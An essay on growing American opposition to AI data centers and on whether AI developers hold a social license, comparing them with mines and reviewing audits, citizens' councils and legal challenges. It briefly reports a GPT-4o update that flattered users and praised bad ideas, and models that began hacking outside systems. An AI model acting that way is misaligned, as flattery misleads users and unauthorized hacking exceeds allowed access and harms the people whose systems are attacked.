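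Local moratoria delay surprisingly few data center projects. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked the projects in areas covered by more than 300 moratoria and found only three likely to be delayed, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three would use 2.3 gigawatts of power, or 11 percent of the 21 gigawatts planned in those areas. The industry expects to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027. Most of the moratoria don't cover a project's site or the permit it needs, or come at the wrong time to delay it. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes some governments restricting data centers before anyone has proposed one. SemiAnalysis left out a pause in Texas, and because it looked only at moratoria, it didn't count projects that ended after a zoning vote or a lawsuit, as the one near Manassas did.

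### What the polls asked

In March 2026, Gallup asked 1,000 American adults by telephone about "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence." Seventy-one percent opposed it (48 percent strongly and 23 percent somewhat) and 27 percent favored it, with a margin of error of 4 points (Gallup, 2026). In the same survey, 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant in their area. The nuclear question mentioned providing electricity for the country, while the data center question mentioned AI, so part of the difference may reflect people's views of electricity and AI.

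Later polls with different wording also found majorities opposed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 percent in March to 61 percent four months later. In a mid-August Heatmap Pro poll of 2,045 registered voters, reported by TechRadar, 75 percent opposed a data center near their community. Only 4 percent would strongly support one, down from 13 percent a year earlier.

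In the largest recent survey, the Pew Research Center questioned 10,548 adults between 20 July and 9 August. A majority said they would be uncomfortable if a new data center started operating in their area (Kennedy 2026, *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*).

| Share of US adults who consider data centers mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
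| Neighbors' quality of life | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Household energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Tax revenue in the area | 12% | 21% | 9 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |

This rise may be partly because more people have heard of data centers. In January, a quarter of adults had heard nothing about them, and Pew did not ask them for an opinion (Pew Research Center, 2026). People who had heard more were also more critical. In Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers' impact are more negative*, 67 percent of those who had heard a lot thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42 percent of those who had heard a little. Learning about data centers may turn people against them, or opponents may follow the news more closely.

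Public meetings make opposition look more widespread than it is. Udinmwen (2026), in *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S*, describes a study in which 90 percent of public comments on data centers at local government meetings were negative. That is well above the opposition in any of these polls, presumably because people who don't mind a project stay at home.

### What the companies offered

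Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), published on 13 January, makes five commitments to the places that host its data centers. The company promises to cover its electricity costs so that local prices don't rise, replenish more water than it uses, create jobs for residents, add to the local tax base, and invest in AI training and nonprofits. GeekWire reports that Microsoft will also not ask for municipal tax breaks and will set up community advisory boards at its major sites.

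Microsoft's electricity promise responds to the complaint about who pays for the grid. The company says it will ask utilities and state commissions to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving it, and it supports a special rate for "Very Large Customers" in Wisconsin. But the commissions set the rates, so Microsoft can't keep this promise alone. It also promises to use water 40 percent more efficiently by 2030, though its total use could still rise if it builds enough new data centers. Its separate promise to replenish water is stronger because it applies to the districts the water comes from, and the company says it will publish its water use for each region. None of the five commitments lets a community refuse a data center.

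A week later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, used language close to that of a social license. He warned that unless AI improved health, education, public services and businesses of all sizes, "we will quickly lose even the social permission" to spend scarce energy on generating tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models produce (dig.watch, *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, 2026). He was talking about society as a whole, but a farmer who lives beside a substation could agree that AI helps hospitals and still object to the substation.

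In *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*, which the Forum published in March, Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes (2026) argue that companies have to earn a social license for data centers through transparency, accountability and visible benefits. They want developers to plan for local needs from the start, for example by using waste heat to warm homes. They also mention the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which several large technology companies signed in 2026. They cite $98 billion in blocked or delayed projects, which is Data Center Watch's figure for the second quarter of 2025.

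Owen and Kemp's criticism of mining companies applies to this article too. Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes call public legitimacy a "competitive business advantage" and treat opposition mainly as a threat to growth. They call communities "stakeholders with leverage" but don't discuss what should happen if a community still says no after a company has done everything they recommend.

Verhulst and Chwalisz (2026), in *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate*, also borrow the idea from mining, but they give residents a larger part. They propose citizens' assemblies, in which a group of residents hears from experts, deliberates and makes recommendations before the main decisions are made. Chwalisz runs an organization that promotes such assemblies, which helps explain her support for them. An assembly in Saline Township would probably have given residents a better hearing, but the developer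 could still have sued unless the law gave the assembly's recommendations some force.

### Is this the wind power gap again?

Research on wind power helps explain why a technology can be popular with its users but unwelcome to people who live near it. In 2007 Rolf Wüstenhagen, Maarten Wolsink and Mary Jean Bürer distinguished three kinds of acceptance of renewable energy. Socio-political acceptance is broad support among the public and policymakers for a technology and the policies behind it. Community acceptance is the willingness of residents and local authorities to host a particular project. Market acceptance is the willingness of consumers to adopt the technology and of investors to fund it.

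Wind power has long had broad public support but has often lacked local acceptance, a difference researchers call a social gap. Derek Bell, Tim Gray and Claire Haggett offered three explanations in 2005: a hostile minority may dominate local decisions, supporters may attach conditions that a project doesn't meet, or people may want wind power only if it is built somewhere else.

Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* reports that voters also accept data centers less readily in their own area than in the country as a whole, and least readily near their homes.

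| Support / opposition among voters | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In their local area | 51% / 26% | 36% / 52% | 25–26% / 65% |
| Near their own home | 37% / 40% | 23% / 64% | 17–18% / 73–74% |

AI lacks the broad support that wind power has. *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (Draeger, 2026) reports that more Americans want the country to stop building data centers than want it to continue. In the Annenberg survey, 39 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next decade, and 18 percent expected a positive one. A hostile minority can't explain the opposition either, since opponents are a majority in every recent poll cited here.

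AI has market acceptance, since many people use chatbots and investors paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares. The widest gap for AI is between what people use and what they approve of. A chatbot works just as well when its data center is in another state, so people can use it and still oppose a data center near their home, just as drivers can oppose a nearby oil refinery. Some people also use AI at work because they're afraid of falling behind colleagues who do. The number of users is therefore weak evidence that the public has granted the industry a social license.

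### The site or the technology?

Opponents mostly give local and environmental reasons. In April, Gallup asked people to explain their views in their own words. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, half of the opponents mentioned resource use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. About a fifth were concerned about the local quality of life, and a similar share were concerned about bills and other costs. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI itself.

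The trend also suggests that people object mainly to the buildings. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points while views of AI's effect on the country stayed the same. Growing fear of AI therefore probably did not cause the rise, although people who already disliked AI may have started opposing data centers once they were in the news.

Local harm can't fully explain the opposition, however. Gallup found that 52 percent of adults who don't worry about the quality of the environment still oppose a data center in their area, and many opponents live nowhere near a proposed site. Gradient Flow argues that data centers have come to represent the larger question of whether people want AI to develop this fast and on these terms. On this view, residents who complain about water may really be objecting that they weren't consulted about AI.

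Some residents who complain about water may really be objecting to AI, but this is hard to test because any complaint about water can be interpreted that way. Researchers could describe the same building to two groups, with the same water use, power use and taxes, and tell one group that it will train AI models and the other that it will store hospital records. The difference in opposition would show how much AI itself matters. Until someone runs such a study, the best reading is that most of the opposition concerns the site and what it costs residents, and that distrust of AI makes people less willing to accept either.

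### Does any of this make models safer?

If opponents object mainly to a data center's location and its effect on their electricity bills, a company can win over many of them without changing how it tests its models. Microsoft's five commitments are consistent with this, because they all concern local costs and benefits rather than model safety. The Forum article likewise recommends stable power prices, careful water use and jobs.

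Local officials have little power to ask for more. A zoning board decides how people may use land and normally has no authority over AI models, just as Canada's nuclear regulator said it had none over the location of the Peterborough plant. The company that appears before the board may be a builder such as QTS or Related Digital, which doesn't train the models its customers will run. A township could therefore refuse a data center because of noise without ever seeing the safety framework of the AI developer that planned to use the site.

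Opposition could still affect safety by slowing the industry, since developers need computing power to train and run more capable models. The effect seems small so far. SemiAnalysis expects moratoria to delay 2.3 gigawatts, about 6 percent of the capacity the industry expects to bring online in 2027. Developers can also move to places that welcome them, and Gradient Flow warns that some of those places have weaker oversight. A delay would give researchers and regulators more time, but it wouldn't require developers to use that time for safety.

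Elections are the more promising route. Environmentalists, labor populists, social conservatives and AI safety advocates are now on the same side of these disputes, and 68 percent of Americans in the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey think the government has done too little to regulate AI. A politician who wins votes by opposing a data center might later support a law on testing models. But the same politician could also satisfy most of those voters with a cap on electricity rates.

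## Where does the comparison between mines and AI developers fail?

A town can refuse a data center, but it has no say over the AI models that run inside one, and the harm from those models may occur far away. A developer could train a model in Wisconsin and run it in Virginia, and a criminal could use it to rob someone in Nairobi. Neighbors had some power over pulp mills when they could detect the harm, organize, get officials to respond and count on someone to penalize the company. These conditions hold much less well for AI models than for mines or data centers.

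| | Mine or pulp mill | Data center | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly the host community | Neighbors and the utility's customers | Potentially anyone, including people who never use it |
| Can they detect it in time? | Often, by smell, sight or water tests | Usually, from noise and electricity bills | Seldom before release |
| Can they organize? | Yes, unless the town is divided or dependent | Yes | Users and experts can, but most of the others have no contact with each other |
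| Which officials can respond? | Regulators, councils, courts | Zoning boards, utility regulators, courts | A few state, national and EU bodies |
| Who can penalize the company? | Regulators, customers, residents who block a road | Local boards that refuse permission | Governments, customers, staff, investors |

### Who is the host community?

A mining company can at least list the households downstream of its mine, but an AI developer can't list everyone its model may affect. Besides its users, a model may affect workers whose jobs it changes and people attacked by someone using it. If it contributes to a pandemic, it may affect everyone. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, note that the public for a general-purpose model keeps "shifting and expanding over time" as people find new uses for it.

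A community this large can't refuse a project the way Esquel did. If everyone had to consent, no developer could release anything. In a majority vote, people who gain from AI could outvote those it endangers, just as a mining town could outvote 20 farmers. National governments can act for large numbers of people, but the American government has the most power over OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and about 96 percent of people live outside the United States.

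In practice, AI companies decide how AI is developed. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), describes a "double legitimacy crisis." The procedural crisis is that people affected by decisions about AI have little influence over them. The structural crisis is that a few companies control the most advanced models, and "an even smaller number of people within them" make the decisions. Better consultation would help only with the procedural crisis, because a developer could hold excellent public meetings about how its next model should behave and still decide alone whether to build it.

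IHRB wants companies to treat affected people as "rights-holders" rather than "stakeholders," and it judges engagement by whether it changes outcomes. Most of what AI developers do would fail this demanding test. But IHRB is less clear about how billions of rights-holders would use their rights. Its remedies for frontier models, such as shared safety standards, independent audits and disclosure of risks before release, would constrain the companies but would not give anyone a vote.

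Oversight is easier when there are only a few companies. California's truckers escaped pressure partly because there were so many of them, whereas a regulator could watch every frontier AI developer at once. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes tech leaders gathered around one White House table in September, when six companies signed an accord on AI safety. But a handful of very rich companies can also influence the officials who are supposed to watch them.

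### Can people detect the harm in time?

Like dioxin, and unlike a bad smell, most of a model's serious dangers are hard for the public to notice. A user can notice a rude answer, but she can't tell from ordinary use whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Finding out takes expert tests, and the most informative ones need access that only the developer can give. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information seldom shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Some models also run only inside the company that built them, so outsiders may not know they exist.

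Developers can respond quickly to harms that users see. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. By contrast, the gap in Anthropic's screening for help with chemical and biological weapons lasted eleven months, and hardly anyone outside the company could have noticed it.

Employees are much better placed to warn of danger, but executives may ignore their warnings. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

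Governments can test models before the public sees them, though the public may not learn how. President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials would not comment on whether they would publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which advocates sent in September, asks the president to publish it. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a company could train its model to answer them. The case for withholding what reviewers look for and what happens if a model fails seems weaker.

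### Can they organize and make a refusal costly?

People don't have to live near each other to organize, and many Americans already think AI is developing too fast. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts the share at 64 percent. But it is hard to turn this opinion into a demand that a particular company can meet. Neighbors of a pulp mill made such a demand when they complained about the smell. Politics is an obvious alternative, but Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that Americans want lawmakers to rein in AI and don't trust either party to do it.

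Lawsuits are difficult too. Cohen and Suzor explain that some courts require a concrete injury, which makes it hard to prevent a harm that is still hypothetical. After a harm occurs, victims have to prove who caused it, and lawyers may not want a slow, expensive case that is unlikely to win much money. People can also campaign against a company directly, but Cohen and Suzor note that technology companies pay more attention to groups that bring in a lot of revenue.

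The fastest penalty anyone has imposed on an AI developer came from its own staff and investors. OpenAI's founders had put a nonprofit board in charge of the company to protect its public mission. In November 2023, the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff threatened to resign, investors applied pressure, and within days Altman was back and most of the board was leaving. The board never gave clear and persuasive reasons for firing him, so this wasn't a straightforward contest between safety and profit. But it shows that staff and investors can force an AI developer to reverse a decision, even one made by the only body whose job was to represent the public.

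### Location, replacement and catastrophe

A mining company needs the agreement of the people who live where the ore is, but an AI developer that meets resistance in one country can sell its product in others. A country can still refuse the product at home. In 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the data protection authority objected to it, and OpenAI added privacy information and an age check to get it restored. The refusal worked because the authority was concerned about how the service treated its users. The same refusal would not have protected an Italian hospital from a hacker abroad who used the same model.

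Models also change too fast for the public to consent to each new one. Rockwood spent seven years getting its permit and its agreement with the communities of the Salar de Atacama. In the seven years to 2026, OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-6. Someone who accepts a chatbot in January may be using a far more capable model under the same brand by June. She would have to accept in advance whatever the company releases next, which is a bit like a community letting a mining company dig anywhere.

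Fast replacement also has an advantage. OpenAI could undo the update that made its model flatter users in days, while people in a valley may have to live with a mine's tailings for centuries. But a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies.

The most important difference is that AI developers, unlike mines, could cause a global catastrophe. The threat to withdraw acceptance deters a company only if people will still be able to carry it out, and if losing acceptance would hurt the company enough. Mines do irreversible damage too, and nobody can rebuild the rock shelters that Rio Tinto destroyed at Juukan Gorge. But people elsewhere could still punish Rio Tinto, and other mining companies could learn from its punishment. After a global catastrophe, there might be nobody able to punish the developer or learn from what happened.

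Even a survivable disaster could cause losses far larger than any penalty a developer could pay. Suppose an AI model helped to cause a pandemic that killed a million people. American agencies have usually valued a life at more than $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost, so the deaths alone would amount to a loss of more than $10 trillion. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it sold shares in November. If its shareholders lost their entire stake, they would still bear less than 15 percent of that loss. The fear of losing public acceptance is therefore too weak to prevent the worst outcomes, although it may work well against ordinary ones.

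People still disagree about how likely such a disaster is. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as "low" in August, yet Basu reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a prospectus that leaked. Brundage and colleagues observe that in many industries, rigorous outside scrutiny began only after a major disaster. The chemical industry, for example, adopted Responsible Care after Bhopal. For the worst AI risks, people would have to object before any disaster had happened.

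### What carries over from mining

Most people can't check a tailings dam or an AI model for themselves, so they have to rely on the company and on whoever inspects it. For this reason, the evidence on procedural fairness probably applies to AI developers too. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, draws on the same field of research to argue that even an AI system's correct decisions look arbitrary if nobody explains them.

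Readers of an AI developer's safety documents also have the same reason for doubt as a chemical plant's neighbors. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be skeptical of companies "checking their own homework," because self-policing has a poor record in other industries. One example is Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety program.

AI developers also face pressure through some of the same indirect routes. Hospitals and banks may hesitate to buy a model they can't evaluate, and Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude harms from AI altogether. A developer that wants these customers has a commercial reason to let outsiders check its claims. At the White House signing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "safety is how trust is earned." A mining executive could have said the same, and the claim would be open to the same doubt,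 because companies can also earn trust by other means.

### Does using AI mean accepting it?

The best argument that the public has accepted AI is that so many people keep using it, though most of them could stop at any time. What people do may be better evidence than what they tell a pollster. Poll answers also aren't stable. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that favorable views of AI rose from 42 to 46 percent in the month to early October, while unfavorable views fell from 51 to 45 percent.

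Other polls show more favorable views of AI. *Harris Poll finds AI curiosity outpaces trust* (2026) reports 48 percent of responses as positive, 26 percent as negative and 25 percent as neutral. Only 9 percent of Navigator's respondents chose neither side, so the difference may come largely from people who had no strong view and told Harris they were neutral. On these figures, it would be wrong to say Americans have rejected AI.

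Some people use AI without approving of it. In Navigator's October poll, more people used AI every week than viewed it favorably, so some weekly users did not view it favorably. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) describes people who ask chatbots even about their own health while remaining skeptical of AI companies. In *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, Johnson (2026) writes that most voters don't trust the companies' leaders to act in society's best interests.

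Using a product is also a much narrower decision than accepting an industry. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has decided that it is useful for recipes. She hasn't agreed to the company's next model or to the speed of development. She also can't accept a risk on behalf of people who never use AI, and they can't protect themselves by avoiding it. In Suchman's terms, use is good evidence of pragmatic legitimacy but not of moral legitimacy. Even pragmatic legitimacy is doubtful when people use AI because their jobs depend on it.

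Abiri makes a similar distinction using social media. The platforms gave people many more ways to speak and organize, but people still questioned why a handful of companies should set the rules for online speech. He concludes that being useful does not authorize a company to govern. He also warns that companies without legitimacy face resistance and regulation, but his example supports this less well. The largest platforms have kept their users and most of their power through years of criticism, so a company can apparently do very well for a long time without being seen as legitimate.

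### Accepted products can be dangerous

Even near-universal public approval of AI would not make the models safer. People objected to a pulp mill's watery plume but overlooked diesel exhaust, and they could misjudge AI in the same way. Before OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, a small test had suggested that users liked the update. A model that refused dangerous requests more often might be safer but less popular, because it would sometimes refuse harmless ones too.

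A safe product may also be unacceptable. Abiri thinks that even "a perfectly benevolent AI" could face a crisis of legitimacy if people didn't recognize anyone's right to set its rules. The dispute over the repository at Bure was also partly about legitimacy.

Acceptance and safety therefore need separate tests. Experts can estimate how likely a model is to cause serious harm, and a favorable poll is no evidence about that. But experts can't decide for everyone whether the benefits are worth the remaining risk. People can judge that properly only if they are told honestly how large the risk is, so any substitute for a host community's voice must give them reliable information as well as some power to refuse.

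### Who could refuse?

Researchers have proposed several ways to give the public some of the influence over AI developers that a host community has over a mine, ranging from expert audits to a citizens' council. The proposals differ greatly in who could say no and what would happen if they did.

| Proposal | Who could refuse | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Graded outside audits | An auditor could find that a safety claim is false or unproven | Warns customers, insurers and regulators, but stops a release only if a law or contract says so |
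| Citizens' council | Randomly chosen citizens could reject a proposed set of principles for AI models | Keeps models trained on those principles out of some federal contracts |
| Public contestation | Groups with a formal right to challenge a company | Can force an answer, a review or a court ruling |
| Regulation aimed at legitimacy | Lawmakers, agencies and people who appeal a decision | Can change a rule or reverse a decision |

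#### Outside audits

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine frontier AI developers using confidential information, much as accountants examine a company's books. They define four levels of assurance because readers should have less confidence in a three-week test than in a three-year inspection.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | Rough cost | Can it detect deliberate deception? |
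|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, tested from outside, and some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | No |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, full safety cases, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Not if it is sophisticated |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Several million dollars a year | Most of it |
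| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Yes, including small hidden training runs |

They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second for the most advanced developers as a near-term goal. In January 2026, they thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if investment began soon. So the level that would satisfy someone who expects the company to cheat doesn't exist yet. Money is not the main obstacle for the richest companies, since $1 million is about 0.001 percent of what Anthropic raised in November.

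The auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models. An auditor could correctly find that a company's best-known model is safe but miss a riskier one that only employees use. A safe model can also become dangerous if the company relaxes a filter or lets it use new tools. Such changes can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

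The strongest objection is that audits may reassure the public without protecting it. Outside certification of Responsible Care produced no discernible drop in emissions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people." Its companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that tests that measure what assessors want to know are notoriously hard to build, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

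The one-page September accord at the White House, for example, which Trump called "morally binding," asks developers to bring in outside evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who may do this work or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from strict qualifications, but she is right that the accord leaves both undefined.

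Brundage and colleagues have a fairly good reply. They would make auditors disclose financial ties, limit movement between auditing and industry jobs, and create a body to audit the auditors. From the third level up, someone other than the audited company would have to pay. Several contributors to the proposal work for organizations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in it too. Some of these ideas are already becoming law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Illinois now requires annual audits of frontier developers, California is setting standards and creating a register of auditors, and Virginia is studying whether to license them.

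Even an excellent auditor can't refuse a model on the public's behalf. An auditor would need to report to a regulator with that power, as the American nuclear industry's own inspectors did.

#### A citizens' council

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (June 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, proposed a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve for two years. The council would pick three constitutions, similar in purpose to the one Anthropic uses to train Claude. AI companies, research groups and members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures could submit candidate constitutions. A developer would have to train its models on one of the three to win federal contracts covered by the scheme.

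A random citizen can't tell whether a model's weights are secure, so the common objection that a lay public can't judge technical risk is partly right. Frazier's plan partly avoids the problem by asking the council about values. Members would study AI for three months and then choose among constitutions instead of writing one. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would check the candidate constitutions for serious risks and evaluate how models trained on them behave. Östhammar's experience also supports the view that citizens can weigh expert disagreements if they have time, money and independent advice, since local politicians there reviewed a nuclear safety case with the help of hired experts.

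Frazier's plan makes the council's advice less independent by having government and industry experts compile the training materials. The council would also be too small to guarantee that every group is represented. A group that makes up 1 percent of Americans has more than 3 million members, but a random council of 100 would have a 37 percent chance of including none of them. The organizers could reserve places for small groups, but people outside the United States would still have no place.

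A more serious objection is that the council couldn't block a model. If it rejected a constitution, the developer could give up the contracts and release the model anyway. Frazier expects few companies to do so, because the contracts are lucrative and other customers may want the same standard. That is plausible, and a steady customer can change a company's behavior. But the council would have to choose three constitutions from whatever people submitted, and Frazier doesn't describe any way for it to decide that nobody should build a certain kind of model yet. The council would influence how AI behaves after someone else had decided to build it, which is close to Murrey and colleagues' complaint about mining.

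Frazier warns of "participation washing," in which a company consults the public for show. He cites Meta's early attempts to let users vote on its policies, which failed because few people voted. He also presents his proposal partly as a way to head off mass opposition to AI. The public could still benefit from the proposal, as the farmers at Quellaveco did from Anglo American's concessions.

#### A right to challenge

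Cohen and Suzor think companies rely too much on orderly consultation, in which the company chooses the questions and keeps the right to ignore the answers. They want the public to be able to contest decisions. For that, people must be able to organize and get information from sources the company doesn't control, and power must be divided among several bodies that can check each other. Those bodies also need protection, because a company can get rid of critics it has appointed. Twitter dissolved its safety council after a change of owner, and Google dismantled its AI ethics board.

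Their best example is robodebt, an Australian scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. Complaints, news reports, class actions, an ombudsman, Senate committees and finally a royal commission together exposed its errors and illegality, so none of them had to do it alone.

Robodebt also shows the main weakness of this approach. The government had sent wrongful demands to hundreds of thousands of people before the challenges stopped it. It could pay the money back, but a catastrophe caused by an AI release could not be undone. Cohen and Suzor propose letting public interest groups take part earlier, when lawmakers and companies write the rules. They concede that courts can't do much until the law sets limits for them to enforce.

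A stronger version would let groups delay a release while a court heard their challenge, as objectors in New Zealand could delay a pulp mill's permit. This would come closest to the power of a host community. It would also bring back the holdout problem, and because developers replace models so quickly, a delay of even six months could amount to a ban. It could also delay a safer replacement for a dangerous model. A right to delay would probably have to apply only to models above some threshold of danger, and someone would have to measure reliably whether a model exceeds it.

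#### Regulation aimed at legitimacy

Abiri argues that lawmakers should make legitimacy a separate goal of AI regulation, alongside safety. He would move important rules into institutions people already recognize, such as legislatures and agencies, and explain them in forms people know how to read. Anyone affected by an important decision could get an impartial review of it. He doesn't think one design could work everywhere, because each society has its own ideas about who may make rules.

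A government could raise public acceptance of AI developers without protecting anyone. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which legal form alone made policies, even online censorship, seem more legitimate to Chinese respondents, despite the lack of guaranteed rights or independent courts. By the same logic, a law requiring developers to publish system cards in a standard format might raise acceptance whether or not it changed any model.

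Abiri sees this risk and calls it "legitimacy-washing." He replies that published rules lose their effect once people see them as theater, and that a democratic public expects to help write the rules and to be able to challenge them. The Chinese study makes the first point less reassuring, because people there responded to legal form that offered them very little. The second point is stronger because critics can check it, using tests such as Abiri's question of whether people can challenge decisions "and sometimes win."

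That test works for someone denied a loan by an AI system. She knows about the decision and can appeal it, and an agency can count how often such appeals succeed. Someone the next model might expose to a pandemic has no decision to appeal. A legislature or regulator would have to be able to refuse on her behalf, by stopping the model before its release.
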